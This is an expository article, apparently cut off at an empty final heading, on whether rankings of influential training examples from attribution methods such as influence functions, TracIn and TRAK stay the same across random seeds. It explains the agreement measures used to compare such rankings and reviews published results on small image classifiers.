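# How reproducible are rankings of influential training examples across seeds and training runs?

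## Influence rankings and the randomness of training

Training-data attribution scores each training example by its effect on a chosen output of the trained model. The output may be a single prediction, such as an image classifier's label for one photograph, or a broader measure, such as accuracy on a test set. Sorting by score gives an influence ranking, from the examples that helped the output most to those that harmed it most. Engineers use these rankings to explain errors, find wrongly labelled data and detect examples that an attacker has planted. With tens of thousands of training examples or more, they usually read only the top of the list. The idea grew out of the regression diagnostics of the 1970s, when statisticians wanted to know how far one odd observation had moved a fitted line.

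*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical case, in which an image classifier labelled an antelope as a deer. The training images that weighed most heavily against the right answer showed antelopes together with other animals, and their labels named the other animal. An engineer might choose the top ten images for relabelling, then train the same network again on the same data with a different seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. The new network may be just as accurate and may even make the same mistake, but the attribution tool may return a different ten images. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) reports such disagreement for every method tested on small image classifiers. This leaves the engineer unsure whether the first list reflected the data or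 only one training run.

### Leaving one example out

Most influence scores try to approximate the removal effect of a single example, the leave-one-out (LOO) effect. Take a training set $D$ of $n$ examples, one of them $z_j$, and a test example $z$. Train one model on all of $D$ and call its weights $\theta$. Train another on everything except $z_j$ and call its weights $\theta_{\setminus j}$. If $L(z;\theta)$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on $z$, then the effect, as Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, write it, is

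$$\tau(z_j,z)=L(z;\theta_{\setminus j})-L(z;\theta).$$

A positive value means that the loss on $z$ goes up once $z_j$ is gone, so $z_j$ was helping.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard illustrate the idea of influence with four chairs. A straight line fitted to the weights and heights of all four predicts that a 10 kg chair is 95 cm tall. Without the one small chair, the prediction is 100 cm. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same 5 cm difference, because the least-squares line through those points is unique. A neural network, however, can fit the training data about equally well with many different settings of its weights, and the setting that a training run reaches depends on where it starts and on the order of the data.

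The more obvious obstacle is the number of trainings required. Scoring all $n$ examples takes $n+1$ trainings, or 50,001 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that even this count assumes deterministic training. When training is random, a single retraining mixes the effect of the missing example with the ordinary difference between two runs, and only repetition separates them. Estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes a number of models that grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many models for each of the $n$ examples.

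### Estimators that avoid retraining

To avoid retraining, researchers usually compute influence scores from an existing model. Most of these methods use the gradient $\nabla L(z;\theta)$, which measures how fast the loss on example $z$ would change with a small change to each weight in $\theta$.

**Influence functions.** Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this tool from robust statistics to deep learning. The calculation gives $z_j$ slightly more weight in the training loss, works out how the best-fitting parameters would shift, and extrapolates. Since removing an example amounts to changing its weight by $-1/n$, the estimated removal effect is

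$$I_{\mathrm{IF}}(z_j,z)=\tfrac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z;\theta)^{\top}(H+\lambda \mathbf{1})^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_j;\theta),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how strongly the other examples resist a shift in each direction. The derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss with the model resting at the bottom. Deep networks satisfy neither condition, and $H$ may then have no usable inverse, so practitioners add the damping term $\lambda$, a small constant along the diagonal.

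Koh and Liang tested the formula on a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits, with $\lambda=0.01$. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes measured after removing each example. They continued training from the finished weights each time, so the test did not include variation from random initialization.

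**Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos.** Grad-Dot drops the Hessian and keeps the dot product of the two gradients:

$$I_{\mathrm{GD}}(z_j,z)=\nabla L(z_j;\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta).$$

Up to the step size, this approximates how far one more training step on $z_j$ would lower the loss on $z$. Grad-Cos divides the product by the lengths of both gradients,

$$I_{\mathrm{GC}}(z_j,z)=\frac{\nabla L(z_j;\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(z_j;\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z;\theta)\rVert},$$

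so that only the angle between them counts. Otherwise a few outliers with very large gradients get inflated scores, a problem that *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) recommends the cosine form, which did best in its tests of whether the retrieved examples depended on the model and looked plausible as explanations.

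Both heuristics go back to Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), who used gradients of the network's output instead of its loss in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*. They avoided the loss because, with noisy labels, its gradients point in random directions at the end of training, which also bears on reproducibility. Later comparisons use loss gradients anyway.

**TracIn.** Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follow the training process itself. Suppose the model learns from one example at a time and has weights $\theta_t$ at step $t$. The ideal form credits $z_j$ with every drop in the loss on $z$ that occurs at a step on $z_j$:

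$$I_{\mathrm{ideal}}(z_j,z)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z_j}\big[L(z;\theta_t)-L(z;\theta_{t+1})\big].$$

Added up over the training set, these credits equal the whole fall in the loss on $z$ from start to finish. The practical form uses $k$ saved checkpoints, copies of the weights from different moments in the run, and sums Grad-Dot over them with the step size $\eta_i$ as a weight:

$$I_{\mathrm{CP}}(z_j,z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z_j;\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_{t_i}).$$

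A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents this version as the practical one, but warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. Garima and colleagues remark that the shortcut ignores the order in which a particular run visited the data. This is an advantage for reproducibility, because the next run will change that order. Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate the effect with two identical copies of one training example. The checkpoint form always gives the copies equal scores, whereas the ideal form can give them scores that differ by several orders of magnitude, only because they were used at different points in training.

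**Representer points.** Yeh and colleagues look only at the network's last layer. If that layer has settled at a stationary point, and training penalised large weights there with strength $\gamma$, then the network's raw score for a class is exactly a sum of contributions from the training examples:

$$I_{\mathrm{RP}}(z_j,z)=\alpha_j\,f_j^{\top}f_z,\qquad \alpha_j=-\frac{1}{2\gamma n}\,\frac{\partial L(z_j;\theta)}{\partial \Phi_j}.$$

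Here $f_j$ and $f_z$ are the features that the earlier layers pass to the last one, and $\Phi_j$ is the network's raw output on $z_j$. An example has influence if its features resemble those of $z$ and the gradient of its loss with respect to $\Phi_j$ is nonzero. Ordinary training rarely leaves the last layer at a stationary point, so users first train that layer a little further.

**TRAK.** The name stands for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat the trained network as if it were a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, a simple model with a known leave-one-out approximation. For one trained model the score is

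$$I_{\mathrm{TRAK}}(z_j,z)=\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_j)\,(1-p_j).$$

The vector $\phi(z)$ is the gradient of the model's output on $z$, projected to fewer dimensions by a random matrix. The matrix $\Phi$ stacks these vectors for the whole training set, and $p_j$ is the model's probability for the correct label of $z_j$. The formula amounts to an influence function that replaces the Hessian with a simpler, better-behaved matrix. The full method also averages over several trained models and shrinks small scores to zero.

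### Which end of the list is the top

In all these formulas, a positive score means the example helped, either by lowering the loss on $z$ or by raising the score of the class in question. Sign conventions vary in published work. Koh and Liang's main quantity is the effect of adding weight to an example, so helpful examples get negative scores. Nguyen and colleagues define the leave-one-out effect as above but print the influence function with the minus sign of the added-weight version. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, reverse the subtraction, taking the full model's measurement minus the reduced model's.

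A subtler difference arises when the model's prediction is wrong. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the training example would lower the model's confidence in its predicted label, whether or not that label is correct. An example that supports a wrong prediction therefore gets a positive score, but it usually gets a negative one when influence is measured by the loss on the true label. Representer points raise the same issue because they explain a class score rather than a loss. For the antelope misclassified as a deer, "the ten images most responsible" could mean the strongest supporters of "deer" or the strongest opponents of "antelope", and these may not be the same ten. Flipping every sign in two rankings doesn't change their correlation, but it changes which examples are at the top,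 so the convention matters when comparing only the first ten or hundred entries.

### What changes when only the run changes

Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the random seed can significantly affect an example's influence, and then, for readability, treat it as fixed and leave it out of their notation. To study reproducibility one has to put it back. Write the score as

$$I(z_j,z;\,r,a),$$

where $r$ stands for everything that distinguishes one training run from another and $a$ for the choices made inside the attribution method. The training set and the method stay fixed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give $r$ a precise meaning: the initial weights and the sequence of batches are random variables, the data determine a probability distribution over trained models, and each run draws one model from it. The reproducibility of a ranking is then a matter of how far the order of the scores moves when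 $r$ changes and $z$ and $a$ do not.

Several things go into $r$:

- The initial weights, which training normally draws at random.
- The order of the data, and with it the composition of the batches, the small groups of examples behind each update.
- The batch size, if someone changes it. This is a setting and not a random draw, but two teams that train "the same" model may well choose differently.
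- The hardware. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and tiny rounding differences can grow over thousands of updates. Two runs with the same seed can drift apart for this reason unless engineers force deterministic operations.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard varied the first three one at a time. Nguyen and colleagues separated the effect of initial weights from that of batch composition by training ten models from different initial weights, then ten from the same initial weights with the data in different orders.

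The other term, $a$, can reorder a list even without retraining. TRAK uses a random projection matrix, and influence functions on large networks rely on a sampled estimate of the inverse Hessian. Koh and Liang averaged ten repeats of 5,000 random draws and found that a single repeat was noisier, but still good enough to identify the most influential points in a logistic regression. But for a digit classifier with about 240,000 parameters, Garima and colleagues found that a randomised estimator gave scores with significant noise. The amount of damping is also a choice, and Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that small changes in it greatly changed the scores.

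Influence rankings also vary with the checkpoint used. When Garima and colleagues used TracIn to look for wrongly labelled images in CIFAR-10, the top tenth of the ranking held more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learns different classes at different times. An experiment that changes the training seed and also redraws the projection or the Hessian sample measures the combined variation from training and from the influence estimate.

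The leave-one-out effect depends on two training runs, $r$ and $r'$, because it compares two trained models. Karthikeyan and Søgaard give both models the same initial weights. Nguyen and colleagues compute the variance over every pairing of a full model with a reduced one, which therefore includes all the ordinary differences between runs. Sharing a seed removes some of that noise, but the two models still diverge because every update after the first appearance of $z_j$ starts from different weights. Even if only one finished model is of interest, so that $\theta$ is fixed, $\theta_{\setminus j}$ still depends on the randomness in retraining.

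*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) observes that influence functions and TracIn can each reproduce their own rankings and still disagree about which examples rank highest, because they define influence differently.

### One prediction or the whole model

Each ranking discussed so far is for a single test example $z$. Koh and Liang computed such a ranking for a model that predicted hospital readmission. They had removed most of the children who were not readmitted from the training data, which left four children, three of them readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these misclassified children, the four training children ranked highest, with 30 to 40 times the influence of the next example. Because the model was a logistic regression, a new seed would not have changed the ranking.

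Other uses call for one ranking of the whole training set. Someone who wants to discard bad data or choose a smaller training set needs each example's value for overall performance. Most influence methods are additive, as Hammoudeh and Lowd explain, so the sum over a test set $T$ serves:

$$V(z_j;\,r,a)=\sum_{z\in T} I(z_j,z;\,r,a).$$

A third quantity, self-influence, sets $z=z_j$ and measures how much an example affects the model's loss on that same example. It also gives a single ranking of the whole training set, and the searches for wrong labels use it, but it is closer to a measure of memorisation than of the example's value.

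Rankings of influence on the whole model and on a single prediction need not be equally reproducible. Summing over many test examples can cancel noise specific to single predictions, but not a change between runs that shifts a training example's score in the same direction on all of them. High agreement between whole-model rankings is therefore weak evidence that the ten most influential training images for one misclassified antelope would stay the same across runs.

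## Measures of agreement between two rankings

Researchers use several measures to compare two rankings of the same $n$ training examples. Two runs can look almost identical on one measure and worse than random on another.

### Overlap and Jaccard similarity

Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked examples in the two runs. Top-k overlap is the share of the list that they have in common,

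$$o=\frac{|T_1\cap T_2|}{k}.$$

This measure ignores order within the lists. Karthikeyan and Søgaard applied it to the top tenth of each ranking, and *Make Every Example Count* (2023) uses it for self-influence in language datasets.

Jaccard similarity divides the intersection by the union instead. Two lists of length $k$ that share $ok$ examples contain $2k-ok$ different examples between them, so

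$$J=\frac{ok}{2k-ok}=\frac{o}{2-o},\qquad o=\frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

If two top-ten lists share five examples, the overlap is 50% and the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 33%. An overlap from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a Jaccard similarity from another. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) measured how much models that fill gaps in databases of facts change with the seed. They preferred overlap because it is easier to interpret.

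The conversion needs lists of equal length, so it fails when researchers select every example above a fixed score. It is also inexact for averages. If one pair of runs agrees completely and another not at all, the average is 50% on both measures, but the formula converts a 50% overlap to 33%.

### Agreement by chance

Two rankings with nothing in common still share some entries near the top. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, worked out how many for a related problem, the choice of which input variables a classifier should use. Fix the first list and draw the second at random. Each of the $k$ members of the first list has probability $k/n$ of appearing in the second, so the expected number in common is $k^2/n$ and the expected overlap is

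$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{k^2}{n}=\frac{k}{n}.$$

Two random rankings of the same dataset share, on average, 10% of their top tenth, which is a Jaccard similarity of about 5%. For the top ten of 50,000 examples, the average overlap is 0.02%, so even one shared example would be unlikely by chance.

Kuncheva's index rescales the overlap so that chance gives zero and identical lists give one:

$$\frac{o-k/n}{1-k/n}.$$

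In her worked example, two runs rank ten variables and agree on two of the top three. The overlap is 67%, the overlap expected by chance is 30%, and the index is 0.52. Of the 120 ways to draw three variables from ten, 22 would match the first list at least as well, so one pair of short lists is weak evidence of reproducibility. This is why researchers average over many test examples.

A low overlap can still be well above chance. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) reports a random baseline of 2.0% for image generators, and several methods reach about 6%. These figures compare the lists for different generated images, not different seeds, but they suggest a second baseline for seed experiments. If a few training examples rank near the top for every output, the lists from two runs can overlap even if they share nothing specific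 to the prediction in question. The overlap between runs for one test example should therefore exceed the overlap between lists for different test examples.

With more than two runs, one can ask what share of the first run's list appears in all $m$ lists. Under chance, a member of that list has to turn up in each of the other $m-1$ lists independently, with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{m-1}.$$

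By chance, five runs would have $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%, of their top-half lists in common. An observed 20% would therefore be about three times chance for five runs, but far below the chance level of 50% for two. The chance level also depends on the denominator. Méroué and colleagues report both the share of the list common to all runs and the intersection of all the lists divided by their union. For the top half and five random runs, the second measure is only about 3%, because the union contains nearly the whole dataset.

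### Correlation over the whole ranking

Correlations use every example. Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves and measures how close they come to lying on a rising straight line when one run is plotted against the other. Spearman's, the rank correlation, replaces each score by its rank first. If $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of example $j$ and there are no ties, it equals

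$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Both range from −1 to 1, have an expected value of zero for unrelated rankings, and give no special weight to the top of the list. A few extreme scores can dominate Pearson's correlation but not Spearman's. The table uses two small invented cases to show how much the lack of extra weight at the top can matter. Runs 1 and 2 come from one experiment, and runs 3 and 4 from another. Each example is numbered by its rank in run 1 or 3, with its rank in run 2 or 4 in brackets.

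| Example | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 19 (4) | 35 | 32 (2) |
| 2 | 21 | 18 (5) | 33 | 36 (1) |
| 3 | 20 | 17 (6) | 25 | −28 (10) |
| 4 | 19 | 22 (1) | 3 | −2 (9) |
| 5 | 18 | 21 (2) | 2 | 1 (7) |
| 6 | 17 | 20 (3) | 1 | −1 (8) |
| 7 | 4 | 4 (7) | −1 | 3 (5) |
| 8 | 3 | 3 (8) | −2 | 2 (6) |
| 9 | 2 | 2 (9) | −26 | 26 (3) |
| 10 | 1 | 1 (10) | −29 | 24 (4) |

In runs 1 and 2, six examples have high scores and four have low ones. Pearson's correlation is 0.96 because both runs clearly separate the two groups. The six high-scoring examples each move three places, so $\sum d_j^2=54$ and $\rho=1-324/990=0.67$. The top three are examples 1, 2 and 3 in one run and 4, 5 and 6 in the other, so their overlap is zero, compared with 30% expected by chance. Adding 990 lower-ranked examples that keep their places raises the rank correlation to 0.9999997, but the overlap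 in the top three remains zero.

Runs 3 and 4 show the opposite pattern. Examples 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 have large scores in both runs, but three of them change sign, and the examples with scores near zero are in a different order. As a result, $\sum d_j^2=164$, the rank correlation is 0.01, and Pearson's correlation is −0.04. Yet the runs share two of their top three examples, and their top five by absolute score overlap 100%.

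When Karthikeyan and Søgaard changed only the initial weights of a small digit classifier, the rank correlation between influence-function scores averaged 0.014, yet the top tenths of the rankings overlapped by 26%. Examples whose scores stay large but change sign between runs would produce this combination, though the two averages alone can't establish that this is the cause. Either way, the runs had more in common than the correlation suggests, but much less than is needed to determine whether an example helped or harmed.

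### Weighting the top of the list

Top-k overlap depends on a single cut-off. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete or share only some entries. It computes the overlap $A_d$ at every depth $d$ and takes a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d.$$

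The persistence parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall with depth. The first ten depths carry nearly all the weight with $p=0.5$, but only about 65% with $p=0.9$. For runs 1 and 2, the overlap is zero through depth 3, 50% at depth 4, 80% at depth 5, and 100% from depth 6 to depth 10. If it is assumed to stay at 100% beyond depth 10, rank-biased overlap is 0.09 with $p=0.5$ and 0.68 with $p=0.9$. A rank-biased overlap value is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $p$.

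Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that sorting tied documents by their identifiers inflates the similarity between two rankings, because the tied documents then appear in the same order in both. The same can happen with influence scores if a method such as TRAK sets many small scores to zero and the software breaks ties by position in the dataset. One remedy Corsi and Urbano propose is to average over all possible orders of the tied items, so if three examples tie for the last two places on a list, each counts as two thirds of a member.

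The coefficient of variation is calculated for one example at a time, as the standard deviation of its scores across runs divided by the absolute value of their mean. It has no units, which helps when methods produce scores on different scales, but it depends heavily on how close the mean is to zero. Scores of 9, 10 and 11 give a coefficient of 0.1, while scores of −0.9, 0.1 and 1.1, which have the same standard deviation, give 10. A low value also doesn't guarantee a stable order. For the six high-scoring examples in runs 1 and 2, the coefficient is only 0.10 to 0.12, yet the top three change completely.

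### Signal, noise and reliability

These measures describe disagreement without explaining it. A simple statistical model connects them to the randomness of training. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, set it out for any number that researchers compute from trained models, such as the difficulty of a training example. For one test example and one attribution method, write the influence score of training example $j$ in run $r$ as

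$$I_{j,r}=s_j+e_{j,r}.$$

The value $s_j$ is the same in all runs, and $e_{j,r}$ is noise specific to run $r$, with an average of zero over runs. This makes $s_j$ the expected influence, the score averaged over all the runs that the training procedure could produce. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of $s_j$ across training examples and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The reliability of a single run is

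$$R=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

the share of the variance in scores that would reappear if the model were trained again.

Two runs are enough to estimate it. Suppose that the noise in one run is independent of the noise in the other and unrelated to $s_j$. The covariance of the two sets of scores is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_j+e_{j,1},\;s_j+e_{j,2})=\mathrm{Var}(s_j)=\tau^2,$$

because every term that involves noise averages to zero. Each run's scores have variance $\tau^2+\sigma^2$. Pearson's correlation divides the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, which is also $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, and so its expected value over a large training set is $R$. If the shared values have variance 4 and the noise has variance 1, two runs should correlate at 0.8. Averaging over several runs raises the reliability by an amount that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

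With more runs, Li and Ni estimate reliability from the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between examples with the variation among repeated scores of the same example. Unlike Pearson's correlation, the version they use for their corrections counts it as disagreement when every score in one run shifts by the same amount, although this does not change the ranking. Estimates can be poor when reliability is low. For difficulty scores within single classes of CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, some estimates fell below zero, although the true value cannot be negative.

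Reliability also depends on the training set and on what the experimenter varied. If the noise variance stays at 1 but the variance of the shared values drops from 4 to 1, as might happen in a dataset of very similar examples, reliability falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If two runs start from the same initial weights and differ only in data order, the effect of those weights counts as part of the shared value. The result is the reliability across data orders, which may overstate agreement between fully independent runs. High reliability means only that the scores repeat, so a method that ranked examples by file size would have a reliability of 1 without measuring influence.

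### Short lists and many runs

A near-tie at the cut-off can change a top-k list even when reliability is high. Take two examples whose shared values differ by $\delta$. If the noise is normally distributed, the weaker example outscores the stronger in a given run with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of three standard deviations of the noise gives under 2%. A gap of one gives 24%, and a gap of a tenth gives 47%, nearly a coin toss. Reversals deep inside the list don't affect the overlap, but a reversal across the cut-off replaces one member with another.

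Overlap is lower for short lists because a larger share of the list lies close to the cut-off. If the shared values and the noise both follow normal distributions and reliability is 0.8, the expected overlap between the same two rankings is about 80% for the top half, 56% for the top tenth, 37% for the top hundredth and 26% for the top thousandth. As the list gets shorter, overlap falls more slowly than the level expected by chance, so a low overlap on a very short list can be strong evidence of a shared signal and still be too low for someone who wants to inspect those examples by hand.

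An example that scores far above the rest doesn't have this problem. When Kuncheva reduced the noise in the selection criterion in her tests on a spam filter, all ten runs chose the frequency of the dollar sign as the first variable, and agreement dipped only for later choices. A short list can be very stable if there is a wide gap in scores below it, which researchers can check for by plotting the sorted scores.

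Overlap between very short lists is also a coarse measure. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compares sets of 75 feature weights estimated from different samples of 2,000 prompts. The cosine similarity of the full weight vectors was about 0.8, but the Jaccard similarity of the top five features ranged from 0.25 (two shared features) to 0.67 (four shared features). For the top 20, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. These are feature weights, not influence scores, but the same arithmetic applies to any ranking.

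Agreement also shrinks as more runs are compared, because each new run can remove examples from the common list but never add any. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel et al., 2026) shows this for a membership-inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a particular example was in its training data. The attack ranks examples by privacy risk rather than influence, but the question of reproducibility is similar. Jebreel and colleagues ran the whole attack on CIFAR-10 twelve times with identical settings and different seeds, training 256 models each time, and recorded which examples it flagged under a very strict threshold. The Jaccard similarity was about 50% for two runs and under 7.6% for all twelve, which together flagged 4,833 different examples but agreed on only 367.

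Part of that collapse comes from the fixed threshold, because unusual confidence in one run can put an example on the list. Jebreel and colleagues also ranked the examples by a risk score and took the top 1%, or 500 examples. Two runs shared 330 of these on average, and all twelve shared 134. If every example on the list had the same 66% chance of making the list in each additional run, all twelve would have shared only about five. The much larger number implies that some examples nearly always make the list, while others make it only in some runs.

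Examples that were in the top 1% in one run but not in another usually still ranked high in the second run. About 70% were within its top 3%, and about 90% were within its top 6%. The rank correlation over all 50,000 examples was 0.835. Agreement was higher for longer lists, as the model of signal and noise predicts. The average Jaccard similarity between two runs rose from 36% for the top 0.1% to 72% for the top 10%.

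The share of top-ranked examples common to all runs tends to fall as runs are added, so a low value for twelve runs is compatible with fairly good agreement between any two. Agreement figures therefore need to be reported with the number of runs. The average Jaccard similarity over all pairs of runs, which Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) use in *f-INE* to compare the consistency of attribution methods, does not inherently fall as runs are added.

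### Repeating the measurement on the same model

Some of the disagreement between two runs may come from random draws in the attribution method rather than from training. To separate the two sources, researchers can compute the scores twice on the same trained model, with fresh draws each time, and compare the agreement between those two rankings with the agreement between rankings from separately trained models.

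The measurement model shows how to read this control. Split the noise variance into a part from training, $\sigma_t^2$, and a part from the attribution method, $\sigma_a^2$. Two measurements of one model have both the shared value and the training noise in common, so their expected correlation is

$$R_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau^2+\sigma_t^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_t^2+\sigma_a^2},$$

whereas separately trained models have only $\tau^2$ in the numerator. The method's share of the noise is then $(1-R_{\text{same}})/(1-R)$. If repeated measurements of one model correlate at 0.9 and measurements of different models at 0.6, the method causes a quarter of the noise and training causes the rest. For a deterministic method such as Grad-Dot, the repeat should give the same scores apart from rounding, and the control then serves mainly as a check on the software.

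*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) applies this control to labels of difficulty rather than influence scores. The researchers trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, in five runs with different seeds. They then sampled several answers to each of 1,023 problems and labelled a problem difficult if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. With 32 answers per problem, the sets of difficult problems from different seeds had a Jaccard similarity of 0.751. When the researchers evaluated one checkpoint twice, changing only the sampled answers, the similarity was only 0.798. Repeated evaluation of a single model therefore reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds (0.202/0.249, where disagreement is one minus the similarity).

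With 128 answers per problem, the share was about 74%, but the comparison between seeds in that case used only one pair. These shares are ratios of Jaccard disagreements, so they roughly indicate how much evaluation noise contributes but don't divide the variance exactly. They are also specific to a noisy yes-or-no label, and an influence method with little internal randomness could show a very different split.

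Requiring agreement among runs didn't eliminate the noise in this experiment. Individual seeds gave between 145 and 150 problems under the published definition of "unlearnable", but the rule that combined all five seeds left only 74. Such a rule favours problems far from the threshold, so it changes which problems are studied as well as how noisy the selection is. Pooling the measurements worked better. On a fixed checkpoint, selecting once from 128 answers per problem gave a Jaccard similarity of 0.877 between repeats, compared with 0.791 for a rule that split the same number of answers into four blocks and required all four to agree.

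Errors in matching examples across runs can also look like training noise. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) corrects an earlier version of its own analysis of how readily image classifiers forget individual training examples. The runs had used different subsets of the data in different orders, but the original code matched examples by row number, so it was usually comparing different images. The resulting rank correlations, between 0.002 and 0.137, made forgetting look unreproducible. Matching the images by file path raised the correlations for the same models to between 0.347 and 0.527.

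The corrected analysis also computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole runs rather than pairs of runs. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so one unusual run affects nine values. Treating the pairs as independent would make the average look more precise than it is. Resampling whole runs suits any average of pairwise agreement between influence rankings.

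## Agreement measured in small image classifiers

Karthikeyan and Søgaard made the first systematic comparison of influence rankings across training runs, using two easy tasks. The first was telling handwritten zeros from ones, with 1,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. The second was telling the letter A from B, with about 800 images from CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten Cyrillic and Latin letters. A small convolutional network reached 95% to 100% accuracy on both. For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image's influence with six estimators and by leave-one-out retraining, which is feasible with so few images.

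The tests varied the initial weights, the data order and the batch size one at a time. In the test of initial weights, for example, every run saw the data in the same order. Each test used four seeds, which make six pairs of runs. The published figures are averages over those pairs and the 200 test images. Each cell in the table gives the rank correlation and then the overlap between the top tenths of the two rankings. Chance would give an overlap of 10%.

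| Method | MNIST, new initial weights | MNIST, new data order | CoMNIST, new initial weights | CoMNIST, new data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.037 / 18.8% | 0.046 / 16.6% | 0.004 / 11.6% | 0.005 / 10.3% |
| Influence functions | 0.014 / 26.1% | 0.066 / 32.8% | 0.004 / 26.8% | 0.005 / 31.7% |
| TracIn, ideal form | 0.693 / 55.3% | 0.432 / 19.0% | 0.650 / 45.2% | 0.497 / 22.3% |
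| TracIn, checkpoint form | 0.830 / 55.8% | 0.954 / 78.6% | 0.937 / 63.0% | 0.953 / 70.4% |
| Representer points | 0.906 / 62.5% | 0.982 / 84.1% | 0.897 / 63.7% | 0.934 / 77.7% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.664 / 59.1% | 0.774 / 81.6% | 0.909 / 63.4% | 0.874 / 74.5% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.867 / 55.4% | 0.956 / 71.2% | 0.824 / 34.6% | 0.882 / 50.3% |

Leave-one-out rankings barely repeated between runs. On CoMNIST, their overlap was almost at chance level. On MNIST, two runs with different initial weights shared about 19 of their top 100 images, compared with 10 for unrelated rankings. This is probably partly because the tasks are easy. When a network already classifies nearly everything correctly, removing one image in a thousand changes little, and ordinary differences between runs can be larger than that change. Nguyen and colleagues later found that noise from initial weights and batch composition often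 hides the influence of a single example, though not for a few pairs of training and test examples.

Influence functions had rank correlations just as close to zero, but their top tenths overlapped about three times as much as expected by chance. Karthikeyan and Søgaard inverted the exact Hessian, so random sampling inside the method can't explain the disagreement, though their choice of damping may have contributed.

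The remaining methods had much higher correlations between runs, but a large part of the top list still changed. For representer points on MNIST, the rank correlation was 0.906 but the overlap was only 62.5%, so new initial weights replaced about 37 of the top 100 images. For checkpoint TracIn, they replaced about 44. Kuncheva's index, which corrects for overlap expected by chance, was 0.58 for representer points, 0.51 for checkpoint TracIn and 0.10 for leave-one-out.

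### What two classes do to the correlations

Grad-Cos on CoMNIST shows the largest gap between the correlation of the scores and the overlap of the top-ranked examples. With new initial weights, Pearson's correlation between the scores was 0.963 and the rank correlation was 0.824, yet only 34.6% of the top tenth stayed the same. If the scores followed normal distributions, a rank correlation of 0.824 would imply an overlap of about 60%.

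A likely explanation is that the labels alone produce much of the correlation. In a two-class task, gradient methods tend to give positive scores to training images of the test image's own class and negative scores to the others. If a method did only this, both runs would rank all 500 MNIST training images of one class above all 500 of the other, with a random order within each class. The rank correlation between the runs would still average 0.75. The top tenths would overlap by 20% on average, because both lists of 100 would come from the same 500 images.

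Two rankings can therefore have a rank correlation of 0.75 on this task without agreeing about which individual images matter, and 20% is a fairer baseline for the overlap than 10%. By that standard, most of the gradient methods still do well, but Grad-Cos on CoMNIST looks much weaker. The ideal form of TracIn has an overlap of 19% on MNIST after a change of data order, which is no better than the labels alone would produce. Karthikeyan and Søgaard didn't report correlations within each class, which would have shown whether the rankings agree about individual images. They also didn't compare the lists for different test images, so some of the overlap may not be specific to the prediction being explained.

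### Which changes mattered most

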